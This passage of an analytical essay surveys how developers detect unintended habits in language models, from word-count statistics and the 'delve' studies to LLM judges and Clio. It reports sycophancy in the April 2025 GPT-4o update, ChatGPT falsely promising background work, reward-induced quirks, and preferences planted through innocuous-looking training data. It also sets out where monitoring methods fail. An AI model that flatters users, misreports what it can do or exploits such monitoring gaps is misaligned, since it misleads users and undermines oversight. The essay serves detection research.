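| Commoner word | 100 | 200 | 2 | 400 and 500 | 0.22 | 3.3 |

The more common word now ranks first, as it should. But the prior also makes a doubling look like a 25 percent rise, so the score is useful for ranking words but misleading as an estimate of how much their use changed.

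*Marked Pedagogies* (2026) uses this method to study how models' feedback on an essay changes with the description of the student in the prompt. It keeps words that occur at least 30 times and have a *z* beyond ±1.96. When the samples are of equal size, a pooled background like this one shrinks *z* to about 58 percent of its ordinary value, so the cut-off is about as strict as 3.4 in an ordinary test. A scan of 100,000 words would still produce dozens of false positives.

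### Finding "delve" without the logs

Outsiders have found models' pet words by scanning published text. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, used 15.1 million abstracts published from 2010 to 2024 and listed in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. For each word they calculated the share of abstracts that contained it each year, then projected the 2024 share from the two years before ChatGPT could have had much effect:

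expected 2024 share = 2022 share + 2 × (2022 share − 2021 share)

If a word had been declining, the expected share of abstracts containing it is its 2022 share. The excess is the difference between the observed and expected shares, or their ratio. The ratio is useful for finding rare words such as "delves", which was 28 times as common as expected, and the difference for finding common words such as "potential", whose share was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected.

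Kobak and colleagues counted 454 of 26,657 words as excess vocabulary in 2024. They set their thresholds so that most words in the years before Covid fell well below them, rather than using a significance test. From 2013 to 2019, no word's frequency exceeded its projection by more than one percentage point. Comparison with earlier years is a better guide to which differences matter than a significance level, because it shows how much word frequencies change in an ordinary year. A developer could set thresholds the same way, using pairs of weeks with no launch between them.

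The kind of excess word also changed. The team sorted the excess words by hand into content and style words without seeing the year each came from. In 2021, at the height of the pandemic, there were 190 excess words, almost all of them content words such as "remdesivir". In 2024, 379 of the 454 excess words were style words, mostly verbs, which new research topics can't easily explain.

Kobak and colleagues then estimated what share of abstracts models had processed. If the share of abstracts containing "potential" is 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, and models account for the excess, models must have processed at least 5.2 percent of abstracts. Combining ten common words raised this minimum to 13.4 percent, and a separate set of 291 rarer words gave 13.6 percent, so the team put the minimum at 13.5 percent for 2024. The method does not distinguish a model writing "delve" from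 a scientist picking up the word from model-written text. The minimum depends on the second effect being much smaller, as the team expects.

A developer has an easier job in one respect, since all the responses in its logs come from models. But it would also have to deal with boilerplate. The team needed more than 100 search patterns to strip copyright notices and similar text from 286,744 abstracts, because a notice that a journal introduces in a particular year looks just like a newly fashionable phrase. Fixed warnings in a chatbot's answers could be mistaken for new habits in the same way.

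Juzek and Ward did more to connect the words to a particular model. They went through the words whose use had increased significantly, starting with the largest percentage increase, and discarded those with an obvious explanation until they had 50 left. "Mash" had become ten times as common for no apparent reason, but ChatGPT isn't known to overuse it. So they had GPT-3.5 write 9,953 abstracts from summaries of real ones, and kept only the words that were significantly more common in its abstracts than in the originals. That left 21 "focal words", including "delve", "intricate" and "underscores".

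### What the corpus studies could show about training

Finding an overused word is easier than finding out why a model overuses it. Juzek and Ward found that the overused words they studied were much rarer in preprint abstracts, news text and Wikipedia than in GPT-3.5's abstracts, which makes pretraining data a less likely source. They also tested how well two versions of Llama 2, one with post-training and one without, predicted abstracts written by humans and by ChatGPT. The post-trained version predicted ChatGPT's abstracts clearly better than the human ones, while the other version predicted them slightly worse. This points to post-training, but doesn't show whether the cause is imitation of examples or training on human preferences. The difference in predictability may also come from something other than the overused words.

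Their direct test of human preferences was inconclusive. Participants in India chose between abstracts with and without focal words and showed no significant preference overall. When an abstract's first sentence contained "delve", they tended to choose the other abstract, perhaps because they had learned to associate the word with ChatGPT.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried again with Llama 3.2, having the base and post-trained versions continue the same 9,853 abstracts. "Nuanced" was 8,342 percent more common in the post-trained version's text, but it appeared only once or twice in the base version's 2.3 million words, a rate of 0.6 per million. Their top twenty also includes "theanine", a compound found in tea, and "radar". They traced "radar" to a few abstracts about radar, which the post-trained model had continued on topic and the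 base model had not. Ranking by percentage can put words that are rare in the base model's text near the top, and a prior would have pushed such words down the list.

For a new preference test, Juzek and Ward built 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length in which one version had many more of the suspect words. In 4,039 ratings, participants chose that version 52.4 percent of the time, which Juzek and Ward report as highly significant. Their significance test treats every rating as independent, although each participant could rate 20 pairs. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and pairs, but they tested its estimate against zero, when an even split would be 50 percent. Their published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4 percent is only one and a half standard errors above an even split, a difference that chance could easily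 produce.

Preference training is therefore a plausible cause of the words' spread, but the evidence is weak. Training could amplify a slight preference among raters, as the Nerdy reward seems to have amplified mentions of goblins, but neither study trained a model on such ratings to test this. Later writers have stretched the evidence further. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) says human feedback is probably the main reason models often use "Not X" contrasts, but acknowledges that it is extrapolating from a study of words to a sentence pattern.

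All these results concern older models. Juzek and Ward worked mainly with GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama, and Kobak and colleagues' data end in 2024, so "delve" may be a poor guide to what a 2026 model overuses. The scanning method has dated less than the word lists. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) applies it to abstracts up to 2026.

The studies also used human writing as a baseline, which a developer might forget to do. If two successive models overuse "delve" equally, counts from before and after the launch will show no change, so the developer needs human writing of the same kind to detect the habit.

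### Other reasons for a rise

A word has more chances to appear in a longer response. If responses double in length and nothing else changes, the share containing a rare word roughly doubles, while the word's rate per thousand words stays the same. But for a habit that occurs once per response, such as a closing offer of help, the rate per thousand words halves even though the habit is just as common. Comparing only responses of similar length avoids both problems.

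A change in the mix of topics can look like a quirk. Suppose "dragon" appears in 2,000 of every 100,000 responses about fantasy games and 5 of every 100,000 others. If fantasy games go from 1 to 3 percent of traffic, the overall prevalence rises from about 25 to 65 per 100,000, a rate ratio of 2.6, with no change in the model. To correct for this, analysts can calculate the prevalence within each topic and combine the results using the same topic shares for both periods, which brings the ratio in this example back to 1. A cruder method, which needs no topic labels, is to leave out responses to user messages that contain the word.

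Totals for a product usually mix several models as well. When users move from a model that rarely mentions gremlins to one that often does, the total rises even though neither model has changed. The developer should count mentions separately for each version and record the date, since a model can change while its name stays the same, as Xiaomi's did.

For seasonal words, the developer can compare the same weeks in different years, or use an older model that is still in service as a control. If "pumpkin" becomes 4 times as common in the new model's answers between September and October, and 3.5 times as common in the old model's, the rise specific to the new model is only a factor of 4 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 1.14. It is better to randomly assign users to the old or new model in the same week, so that both models get a similar mix of topics in the same season.

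A quirk limited to a small group of users can also be hard to see in the total. Suppose a word's prevalence rises from 10 to 100 per 100,000 responses under a setting that accounts for 1 percent of responses, and stays at 10 elsewhere. The overall prevalence rises only to 10.9, and detecting that would take about 20 million responses per period. Within the setting, about 10,700 responses would be enough, which the developer would collect from about 1.1 million responses overall. This is why splitting the data by personality was so useful in the goblin case. Kobak and colleagues' results also varied by group, with a minimum of 13.5 percent for all abstracts but 41 percent for computation papers from China.

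Splitting the logs into groups means more tests and so a stricter threshold for each one. Scanning 100,000 words in each of 50 groups takes 5 million tests, but the stricter threshold requires only about a quarter more responses per group than scanning a single group would. Many groups will not have that many responses, and a developer can only split the logs by fields it recorded.

### Counting only the uses that don't belong

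After all these corrections, a search still counts the goblins in a fairy tale along with the ones in a debugging answer. Wu and colleagues therefore define a second measure, contextually unwarranted incidence:

*U* = (number of responses with at least one unnecessary or inappropriate use) ÷ (number of all responses)

*U* has the same denominator as ordinary prevalence, so it can never be higher. It also comes closer to the definition of a quirk.

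Prevalence and *U* can change by very different amounts. Suppose that a word goes from 10 to 27.5 per 100,000 responses, and that readers judge 20 percent of the responses containing it to be unwarranted before the launch and 70 percent after. Then *U* rises nearly tenfold, from 2 to about 19 per 100,000, while the rate ratio for prevalence is only 2.75. If a popular new game had caused the increase instead, prevalence might have risen just as much while *U* hardly changed.

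No search pattern can calculate *U*, because appropriate and inappropriate uses may consist of the same words. OpenAI had to judge whether the uses of "frog" were appropriate before it could clear the word. The problem is worse for sentence patterns. Wu and colleagues point out that a contrast such as "not X but Y" can draw a real distinction or merely add emphasis. More elaborate statistics don't remove the need for judgement either. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, measure the distance between whole distributions of a model's responses, and note that this distance alone doesn't show whether a change is desirable.

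Readers will disagree about some cases, since a metaphor that one person finds lively may strike another as an irritating tic. Wu and colleagues recommend giving annotators examples of both appropriate and inappropriate use, and reporting how often the annotators agree and which cases they could not resolve. The annotators also shouldn't know which model or period a response came from, or they may find more tics where they expect them.

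For a rare word, someone has to judge only the responses that contain it. The illustrative test of 96,000 responses per period would produce about 36 of these, which one person could read in an afternoon. Common words have too many matches to read in full, so they need a random sample. With 100 sampled matches, an estimated share of 70 percent would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. If a scan returns hundreds of candidate words, a developer may want a language model to do the first reading, although the model would also make errors.

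## What text search misses

All of these methods start from a word, but many habits aren't tied to a particular word. A model can become more flattering, stop mentioning a risk or start calling the same tool twice without any single word becoming noticeably more common. The essay that attributed the discovery of the goblins to a single noun bases a larger argument on this point.

### The argument from a single noun

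The essay presents the goblins as a small, real version of the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which a machine pursues a narrow goal by means its makers never wanted. OpenAI rewarded a nerdy style, the model learned a surface feature that earned the reward, and the feature spread to prompts where the reward did not apply. None of this requires a scheming or especially intelligent machine. The essay predicts that most such side effects will be harder to spot than a noun, such as shifts in how often a model calls tools, how it formats answers, how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy, or how it frames ambiguous questions. It concludes that such side effects are probably much more common than the known cases.

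The author treats the spread beyond the Nerdy prompt as confirmed, which is more than OpenAI's evidence can show. The claim about detection doesn't depend on that, however, and its first half follows from how search works. Someone has to choose a pattern before counting it, and the count is only as good as the fit between the pattern and the habit. Precision is the share of matches that are real instances of the habit. Recall is the share of real instances that the pattern matches. Then

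actual prevalence = prevalence of matches × precision ÷ recall

Suppose a list of stock compliments matches 400 of every 100,000 responses, half of the matches are real flattery (the precision), and the list catches a fifth of all flattery (the recall). Flattery then occurs in 400 × 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 1,000 of every 100,000 responses. A developer can estimate precision by reading a sample of the matches. Estimating recall means reading responses that did not match, and only about one in 125 of those contains flattery. If a habit occurs in 33 of every 100,000 responses and the search pattern misses half of them, a reader would have to read about 6,000 unmatched responses for each instance found. A search for "goblin" avoids most of this problem because the word has few synonyms.

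People also notice and report a habit more easily when it involves a specific noun. One employee could ask colleagues to add "goblin" to a check, and users could complain about goblins by name, but they would find it harder to complain that a model is slightly overconfident.

The claim that unnoticed cases are much more common has weaker support. It is inferred from a selection effect. If some kinds of habit are harder to find, the known cases will underrepresent them, but this doesn't show by how much. Suppose that developers know of 10 quirks of wording and 5 of other kinds, and that half of all wording quirks are found, so another 10 remain unknown. If half of the other quirks are also found, 5 of those remain unknown, but if only one in twenty is found, 95 do. The known cases are the same in both scenarios, so they can't show whether 15 quirks are still hidden or 105, and the author gives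 no count that could.

The formatting features mentioned earlier, which increased along with reward, are some independent reason to expect habits other than pet words. But they are weak evidence about how many such habits go unnoticed, since paragraph breaks are easy to see.

A developer could roughly estimate the total number of quirks with a method ecologists use to count animals. If text search finds 20 quirks, user complaints reveal 15, and 5 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60, of which 30 are still unknown. The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a quirk more likely to be on the other. Quirks involving memorable words probably tend to appear on both, which would make the estimate too low.

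### Habits without a word of their own

Many habits that a word count misses leave other traces that can be counted. A model's choice of tool or action is often the easiest to count, even though the final answer may not show it, because a log of tool calls can store the tool's name and arguments in separate fields. When GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator, the calls presumably contained little except arithmetic, so a search for digits and operators could have found many of them once somebody suspected the habit.

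Programs can easily measure some aspects of sentence and response structure, such as headings, bullet points and length. They can also find any run of eight words that occurs twice in a response without being given the words in advance. Wu and colleagues describe a published measure, EQ-Bench's Slop Score, that gives explicit weights to overused words, contrast constructions and three-word sequences in creative writing and essays. Search patterns for contrasts are crude, though. A search for "not" followed by "but" will match "the meeting is not on Monday but on Tuesday", which is useful information, and miss "This isn't a bug. It's a warning."

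Even with a perfect search pattern, someone would still have to judge whether each contrast belongs, and readers differ on that. Wu and colleagues cite two posts from September 2026 on the Chinese site Weibo. One writer criticised contrasts that insert a pointless negation, while the other noted that people write that way too and recommended judging whole passages.

When a habit can be worded in many ways, text search can miss a change in it, mostly because each wording is rare. Flattery can be "great question", "what a sharp observation" or "you've put your finger on it". Suppose it occurs in 1 percent of responses, spread evenly over 200 phrasings, and an update doubles it. Each phrasing goes from 5 to 10 per 100,000 responses. By the sample-size formula used earlier for a suspected word, detecting that rise in one phrasing would take about 470,000 responses per period. A method that recognised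 flattery in any wording would need only about 2,300. Searching for a list of the most common phrasings would require a number somewhere in between, and the developer wouldn't know how much of the flattery the list covers.

Each additional language adds more wordings to search for. Wu and colleagues warn that English lists of telltale words transfer poorly to Chinese, where an analyst also needs explicit rules for dividing the text into words. One user of the Chinese site Xiaohongshu complained that ChatGPT overused the connectors meaning "even" and "however". Translating "delve" would not have led anyone to search for those words. A developer would need a separate word list for each language, and readers who know that language.

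Habits that appear only in certain contexts are harder to find when the log doesn't record the context. OpenAI could split goblin mentions by personality because the personality was a recorded setting, but a user's mood usually isn't recorded. Wu and colleagues summarise an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), who fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. On consequential tasks, the warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals'. The warmer models also affirmed false beliefs more often, particularly when the prompt expressed sadness, though their scores on standard benchmarks held up. To find this in production traffic, a developer would have to identify sad users who were mistaken about something and check the answers they received. Searching for "sad" would find some of the sad users but wouldn't help the developer check the answers.

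Omissions are even harder to find. Grep can list the files that don't contain a given word. Suppose that a model stops mentioning that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach. Nearly every response in the log lacks the word "stomach", so the search is useless until someone restricts it to answers that recommend ibuprofen. Even then, it will flag an answer that says to take the tablets with food, which gives much the same advice. The method works only if the developer can name both the missing item and the answers that should include it, which means they have already guessed the habit.

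A model's confidence or framing may shift without any change in its wording. Suppose a model writes "I'm fairly sure" in 10,000 answers a week before and after an update, but the share of those answers that are correct falls from 85 to 70 percent. A text search would show no change. Only a comparison with the right answers would reveal the shift, and production logs seldom contain those. Similarly, when a model changes its answer after a user objects, a search for "you're right" finds cases where it corrected a real mistake as well as cases where it abandoned a correct answer. SycEval, a test by Fanous and colleagues (2025) that Wu and colleagues describe, therefore counts changes towards the truth separately from changes towards falsehood.

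There is no correct answer to check a response's framing against. Wu and colleagues quote a user who prefers an older Gemini model for advice because Gemini 3.8 Flash seems to moralise. Searching for "should" would be a poor test for moralising, since most advice contains the word.

### GPT-4o: good ratings for a worse model

Developers have other measures besides word counts, notably users' ratings, but the ratings were misleading for the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. These ways of pleasing the user share no vocabulary, and some would be hard to recognise without knowing the user's situation.

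OpenAI had three kinds of evidence before the release. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. In an A/B test, it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and patterns of use with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI's own experts also talked to the model, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

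OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but it did not ask its expert testers to check for it, and some of them were more worried about a change in tone and style. It also had no pre-release evaluation that tracked sycophancy. The company relied on favourable numbers despite a few people's unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was probably less informative than it looked. It measured the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which the update had also used as a reward. If the model had learned to get approval by agreeing with people, that fault would have shown up in the test as an improvement. OpenAI says the test lacked the right signals to show the problem in enough detail. In its first public statement, copied to its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how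 people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

Experiments suggest that people may rate such behaviour highly even when it does them no good. Wu and colleagues report that Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 participants and found that validating advice made people less willing to accept responsibility or repair a conflict. The participants still preferred the validating assistants and trusted them more. A larger A/B test would therefore have measured users' preferences more precisely without showing OpenAI whether the behaviour was good for them.

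OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, over the next two days. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Staff changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This counts against a strong version of the noun argument. The flattery had no word of its own, yet it was noticed within days, whereas OpenAI needed several months and a second investigation to trace the goblins. But the flattery was a large change in the product's default behaviour, and a smaller one might have gone unnoticed. OpenAI calls the model "noticeably more sycophantic" but doesn't publish how common the flattery was before or after the change, so its exact size is hard to judge.

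Text search might have helped a little. An A/B test gives both models similar users at the same time, so a developer can fairly compare the wording of their answers. Searching those answers for stock compliments would probably have detected a sharp rise in open flattery, but not the encouragement of impulsive decisions. OpenAI doesn't mention making such a comparison.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good. The new evaluations should help with sycophancy, but they do less to catch the next unintended habit. OpenAI accepts that it can't predict every issue and that real-world use helps it spot subtle changes in tone or style.

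### Xiaomi: counting repeated tool calls

Tool calls suit a richer kind of text search, as a case at Xiaomi in September 2026 showed. Franzen (2026) reported in *'Better than DeepSeek'* that the company's MiMo-V2.6-Pro had gone straight to the top of one independent ranking of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Xiaomi released the model on 22 September and replaced it three days later, under the same name, because of repeated tool calls. The company described the fault in a technical post on 27 September.

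By Wu and colleagues' account, Xiaomi counted a repetition when a single response contained calls with the same tool name and the same normalised arguments. The arguments are in JSON, a text format in which each value has a label. Two calls can mean the same thing and still differ as text:

- {"city": "Paris", "unit": "C"}
- {"unit":"C","city":"Paris"}

A plain search for duplicate lines would treat these as different. Normalising generally means putting the labels in a fixed order and removing stray spaces, which makes the two identical. A program can then flag any response that repeats the same combination of tool and arguments. Unlike a search for "goblin", this doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular tool or argument beforehand.

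This definition probably has high precision. A model that issues several calls in one response usually does so before seeing any of the results, so requesting the same weather report twice is almost always a waste. Repeated calls can be useful when a tool's results vary, as with one that rolls a die.

Its recall is less certain. Wu and colleagues point out that the definition excludes repetition across turns and calls with nearly identical arguments. It would not count a model that searches for "weather Paris" and then "Paris weather", or one that reads lines 1 to 100 of a file and then lines 1 to 101. A fall in Xiaomi's figure could therefore mean that the habit had gone or that the model had begun to vary its arguments slightly.

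Repetition across turns happens in other models. In *Gemini 2.5-flash stuck in a tool call loop*, a user of Google's developer forum described rare cases in which the model kept calling a tool with the same parameters after receiving the result. This happened when the user combined tools with a request for structured output, and less often when the model's reasoning was switched off. If each call came in a separate response, a count like Xiaomi's would have missed the repetition. The user's report doesn't establish whether training or the software around the model was responsible.

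Counting repetitions across turns can also flag warranted ones, such as a program checking every minute whether a job has finished. In its documentation for the Kimi family of models, Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, recommends that software using the model add a reminder to the conversation after three identical calls in a row, a stronger one after five, and the stronger one again after eight. To avoid false alarms, it advises doing this only if the result of the call also shows no new progress. Deciding what counts as progress may not be mechanical, unlike comparing tool names and arguments.

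The rates Xiaomi reported also varied with the agent framework, the software that carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results. An overall rate would therefore depend on which frameworks were popular at the time, so the developer should measure the rate separately for each one. Some of the variation might come from the frameworks rather than the model.

Wu and colleagues found no independent reproduction of Xiaomi's measurements. Outsiders could in principle test the model themselves, since its weights are open. But Xiaomi's logs can't cover use on other people's computers, and replacing the version on its own service would not have changed copies of the weights people had already downloaded.

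### Why searching the training data can fail too

If the logs are hard to search, a developer might look for a habit's source in the training data, as OpenAI did when it searched GPT-5.5's SFT examples for creature words. But everything that makes a habit hard to find in the logs also makes it hard to find in the training data, and the data may not contain the habit. Each change in the GPT-4o update had looked beneficial on its own, and a fault that comes from the balance between rewards may not be visible in any single example.

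Training examples can also pass on a preference that none of them mentions, an effect called subliminal learning. In one kind of demonstration, a model trained on innocuous data such as sequences of numbers comes to prefer a particular animal. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect and cites earlier work on it, including Cloud and colleagues (2025).

Wang and colleagues built four datasets to shift a model's preferences towards pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. People and language models screened the examples for keywords and meaning, so that the remaining examples appeared unrelated to the target. The team then fine-tuned the model Qwen3-14B on each dataset and asked it variants of questions such as "What is your favourite animal?", sampling ten answers to each. The bias rate is the share of answers that contain the target.

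The team also tried to predict the result before training. One baseline searched the data for keywords, and another had GPT-4o judge the data's meaning. The last column of the table shows predictions from the team's own method, Manipulating Data Features (MDF).

| Target | Bias rate before training | After training | Keyword and meaning baselines | MDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 0% | 22.0% |
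| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 0% | 25.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 0% | 13.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 0% | 83.0% |

After training on 8,747 examples that appeared to have nothing to do with Reagan, the model gave his name almost every time. A developer who searched those examples for his name would have had no reason to worry.

The baselines were almost bound to find nothing, because they searched for the same kinds of telltale words and meanings that the team had already filtered out. The experiment shows that data can pass such a screen and still change a model's preferences, but not how often keyword searches fail on ordinary training data. Nobody has filtered ordinary data in this way, so telltale examples can be easy to find, as the goblin examples in OpenAI's data were.

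New York City did not fit the pattern. The dataset that should have made the city more popular cut its bias rate from 75.8 to 3.4 percent. But training on a comparison dataset with no intended bias also cut the rate, to 0.8 percent, so most of the drop probably came from fine-tuning in general. Wang and colleagues call the result an anomaly and leave it for future work.

The effects in their safety experiments were smaller. Fine-tuning the same model on ordinary instruction-following examples, with no safety-related content, raised its rate of unsafe responses from 40.75 to 44.85 percent. Training on secure computer code raised it to 47.85 percent, slightly more than training on insecure code did. Differences of a few percentage points could partly be chance. If they are real, searching for harmful material would not have helped, because the instruction data contained none.

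MDF does not look for suspicious content. It passes the training examples through the model before any fine-tuning, records the internal activity at the last token of each example, and averages the results. It then adds a multiple of that average while the model answers the test questions:

altered activity = normal activity + α × average activity for the training examples

If the altered model mentions pandas more often, the team predicts that training on the data would have a similar effect. The average carries statistical traces that someone reading the data can't see, and it takes little compute to calculate. On Qwen3-14B, the panda prediction took 449 seconds of processor time, while fine-tuning took 2,519. Four Reagan examples were enough to move the predicted rate in the right direction, from 9.4 to 15.6 percent.

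The predictions are rough. MDF greatly underestimated the change for Reagan and got the direction wrong for New York City, where the uninformative prediction of zero happened to be much closer. Wang and colleagues also tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, which a developer could not pick out without knowing the answer. With α at 3 or above, the model's output tended to become repetitive nonsense. Every example in each biased dataset also came from the set designed to shift the preference. Real training data would nearly always mix such examples with normal data, which the team accepts would be harder to assess.

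Filtering out creature words is sensible for a developer in OpenAI's position, but it doesn't guarantee that the next model will lack the habit. Some of the remaining examples could still encourage it, either through other words or through patterns that no reader would recognise. Nobody has shown that this happened with the goblins, and the experiments used purpose-built data. The remedy is to test the trained model as well as the data.

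Such a test still depends on asking the right questions. Wang and colleagues asked about favourite animals and leaders because they had designed the data to change those answers. A developer looking for an unknown habit doesn't know what to ask, and would need a method for reading many different conversations and reporting what seems odd.

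## Reading conversations with language-model judges

Developers can use a language model, called a judge, to read the conversations. The judge receives a conversation and a question about it, and returns a score or a short description. The question replaces the search pattern. For example, "Does the assistant praise the user more than the work deserves?" covers flattery in any wording and in any language the judge can read. The judge can also take into account what the user wrote, which a search pattern does not.

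That question still names the habit in advance. The judge can instead be asked "What, if anything, did the assistant do wrong?", but it then answers in free text, and someone has to group the answers before a recurring habit stands out. The judge might write "offers to continue instead of continuing" for one conversation, "asks permission before every step" for another and "ends each reply with a question" for a third, and all three may describe the same habit. *Insights Generator* (2026), which concerns records of AI agents at work, includes a rule that such findings should be merged if they describe the same behaviour, even when they frame it differently or give different estimates of how common it is.

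A developer with thousands of findings can automate the grouping. An embedding model converts each finding into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the lists into a chosen number of clusters. It assigns each list to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. A language model then reads examples from each cluster and writes a title for it. The clusters help the developer distinguish a problem that appears in 400 findings from one that appears once. The size of a cluster depends partly on how many clusters the developer asked for, so it is only a rough guide to how common a problem is.

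### OpenAI's search for worsening moods

Sheahan put an open question of this kind to OpenAI's internal reasoning models, but only about conversations in which the user's mood got worse. The idea is that people react when a model fails them, sometimes without realising it. The procedure has three steps:

1. Judges look for worsening moods in past ChatGPT conversations, using only those of users whose settings allow it.
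2. For each one, a judge considers whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that might explain the change, and quotes its evidence.
3. Models cluster and summarise the diagnoses.

In one case, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but the request could have meant either some cells or whole rows. The code deleted whole rows, and the user reported losing everything. Without that report, a judge would have had little reason to suspect the code. In another case, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and gave delivery times. The user waited for hours. One discovery was partly luck, because the judge mistook the distress in some messages for the user's own. The user wanted help rewriting the messages, which begged someone for a gift card.

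Conversations with a worsening mood were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave. Sheahan doesn't report the violation rate for either group. Reading only the conversations with a worsening mood finds violations more efficiently, but it can still miss most of them. For example, if moods worsen in 5 percent of conversations and violations are twice as common there as elsewhere, those conversations make up only about 9.5 percent of all conversations with violations (2 × 5 ÷ (2 × 5 + 95)).

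The doubling also doesn't show that the violations upset the users, because people who are already distressed may raise subjects that ChatGPT handles badly. A complaint may also help the judge detect a violation it would otherwise have missed, as with the macro, so part of the difference could come from easier detection.

The "nagging opt-ins" conversation, which has an offer to continue after almost every turn, best shows what a judge adds to text search. The habit is the repeated offer, whose wording can change each time ("Would you like me to...", "Shall I go ahead and..."). A program could count messages that end in a question, but it couldn't easily separate needless questions from necessary ones, such as the one ChatGPT should have asked in the Excel case.

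The judge considered the conversation as a whole, and Sheahan classifies the fault as a borderline breach of the Model Spec's rule against redundant text. One conversation doesn't establish a habit, so the clustering matters, but Sheahan doesn't report how many conversations were in each cluster. Once a judge has described the pattern, a developer can collect the common closing phrases and go back to counting them, which takes little compute.

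### Known differences between models, and better judges

Sheahan tested whether the judges could find differences that OpenAI already knew existed between its models, without being told what to look for. The faults they found were more likely to concern conversational tone in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o, which matched complaints that GPT-5 was less warm. GPT-5 also made fewer untrue statements and was better at handling requests that conflicted with OpenAI's content policies. GPT-5.1 improved on GPT-5 in following instructions, conversational flow, honesty and correctness. These differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

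The result about tone is a share of all faults, which can rise even if tone doesn't change. For example, if GPT-4o had 60 factual faults and 20 faults of tone per 100,000 conversations, and GPT-5 had 20 of each, faults of tone would rise from a quarter of all faults to half without becoming more common. The complaints on social media make a real change in tone likely, but the judges' finding alone doesn't establish one.

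Recovering known differences is also easier than finding an unknown quirk. Sheahan's published findings include neither GPT-5.1's goblins nor the overfamiliar tone that its users complained about. Those findings are only a selection, but a search that starts from users' bad moods is unlikely to find a joke that most people enjoy or ignore.

Sheahan also compared three OpenAI models as judges: o1, o3 and GPT-5, from oldest to newest. The test set combined production conversations with ones in which people had deliberately tried to provoke bad behaviour. Each judge scored the severity of any fault from 0 to 7, and human experts supplied the reference labels. GPT-5's scores were closest to the experts' and o1's were furthest. The models ranked in the same order on F1, which combines precision and recall, and the newer models' gains came from better recall. Giving a judge more time to reason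 also helped, but less than using a newer model.

Sheahan concludes that even o1 was not capable enough for this work, and expects detection to keep improving as models do. The comparison supports the first claim better than the second, since it covers only three models from one company. GPT-5, the best judge, was also judging some of its own responses. The test set contained a higher proportion of problematic conversations than production traffic does, so precision would be much lower in use.

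### Clio and its successors

Anthropic had built an earlier system for reading conversations in bulk, with a different aim. It wanted to learn what people used Claude for without having staff read individual chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five stages:

1. Extract "facets" from each conversation, such as the task, the language and the number of turns. A model writes the ones that need interpretation.
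2. Embed one of the written facets and cluster the results with k-means.
3. Have a model read a sample from each cluster and write a title and summary.
4. Group the clusters into broader categories, so that analysts can start with a few dozen headings and work down to thousands.
5. Display the clusters on a map that analysts can colour by other facets.

To protect privacy, Clio prompts the model to leave private details out of both the facets and the cluster summaries. Clio also discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and another model removes any remaining summary that contains private information.

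The team tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic chats in several languages. Clio assigned 94 percent to the correct category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. But the test covered topics, which are usually easier to identify than a model's faults, and the chats were based on a neat list of topics, which real users don't follow. A separate privacy audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final clusters, though it doesn't rule out that someone could extract such information deliberately, a risk that *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines.

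Clio, which clusters conversations by meaning, grouped requests from networks of abusive accounts, including some in formats that would have evaded simple string matching. It is also cheap to run, and its team estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81.

The privacy thresholds make Clio poorly suited to rare quirks, though. *CLIOPATRA* gives 50 conversations as an example minimum cluster size. A habit that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations would produce 10 examples in a run of 100,000, and Clio would discard them even if it had grouped them perfectly. Reaching 50 would take 500,000 conversations. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for rare patterns and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the size thresholds and the final audit, and restricts the results to a few authorised staff.

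The same design can be applied to a model's responses as well as users' requests. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) examined which values Claude's responses expressed, such as "transparency" or "healthy boundaries". From 700,000 conversations in one week of February 2025, they kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgement, and found 3,307 distinct values. Human reviewers agreed that the extracted values fitted the conversations 98.8 percent of the time, but this figure measures precision and doesn't show how many values the extraction missed.

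The most common values, such as "helpfulness" (in 23.4 percent of the conversations), were unsurprising. Rare values were more useful for finding faults, because some undesirable ones pointed to possible jailbreaks, in which users had got around Claude's training. The team passed these to safety staff. Huang and colleagues also tested which values were unusually common in which tasks, much as OpenAI split goblin mentions by personality. For example, "healthy boundaries" was disproportionately common in relationship advice.

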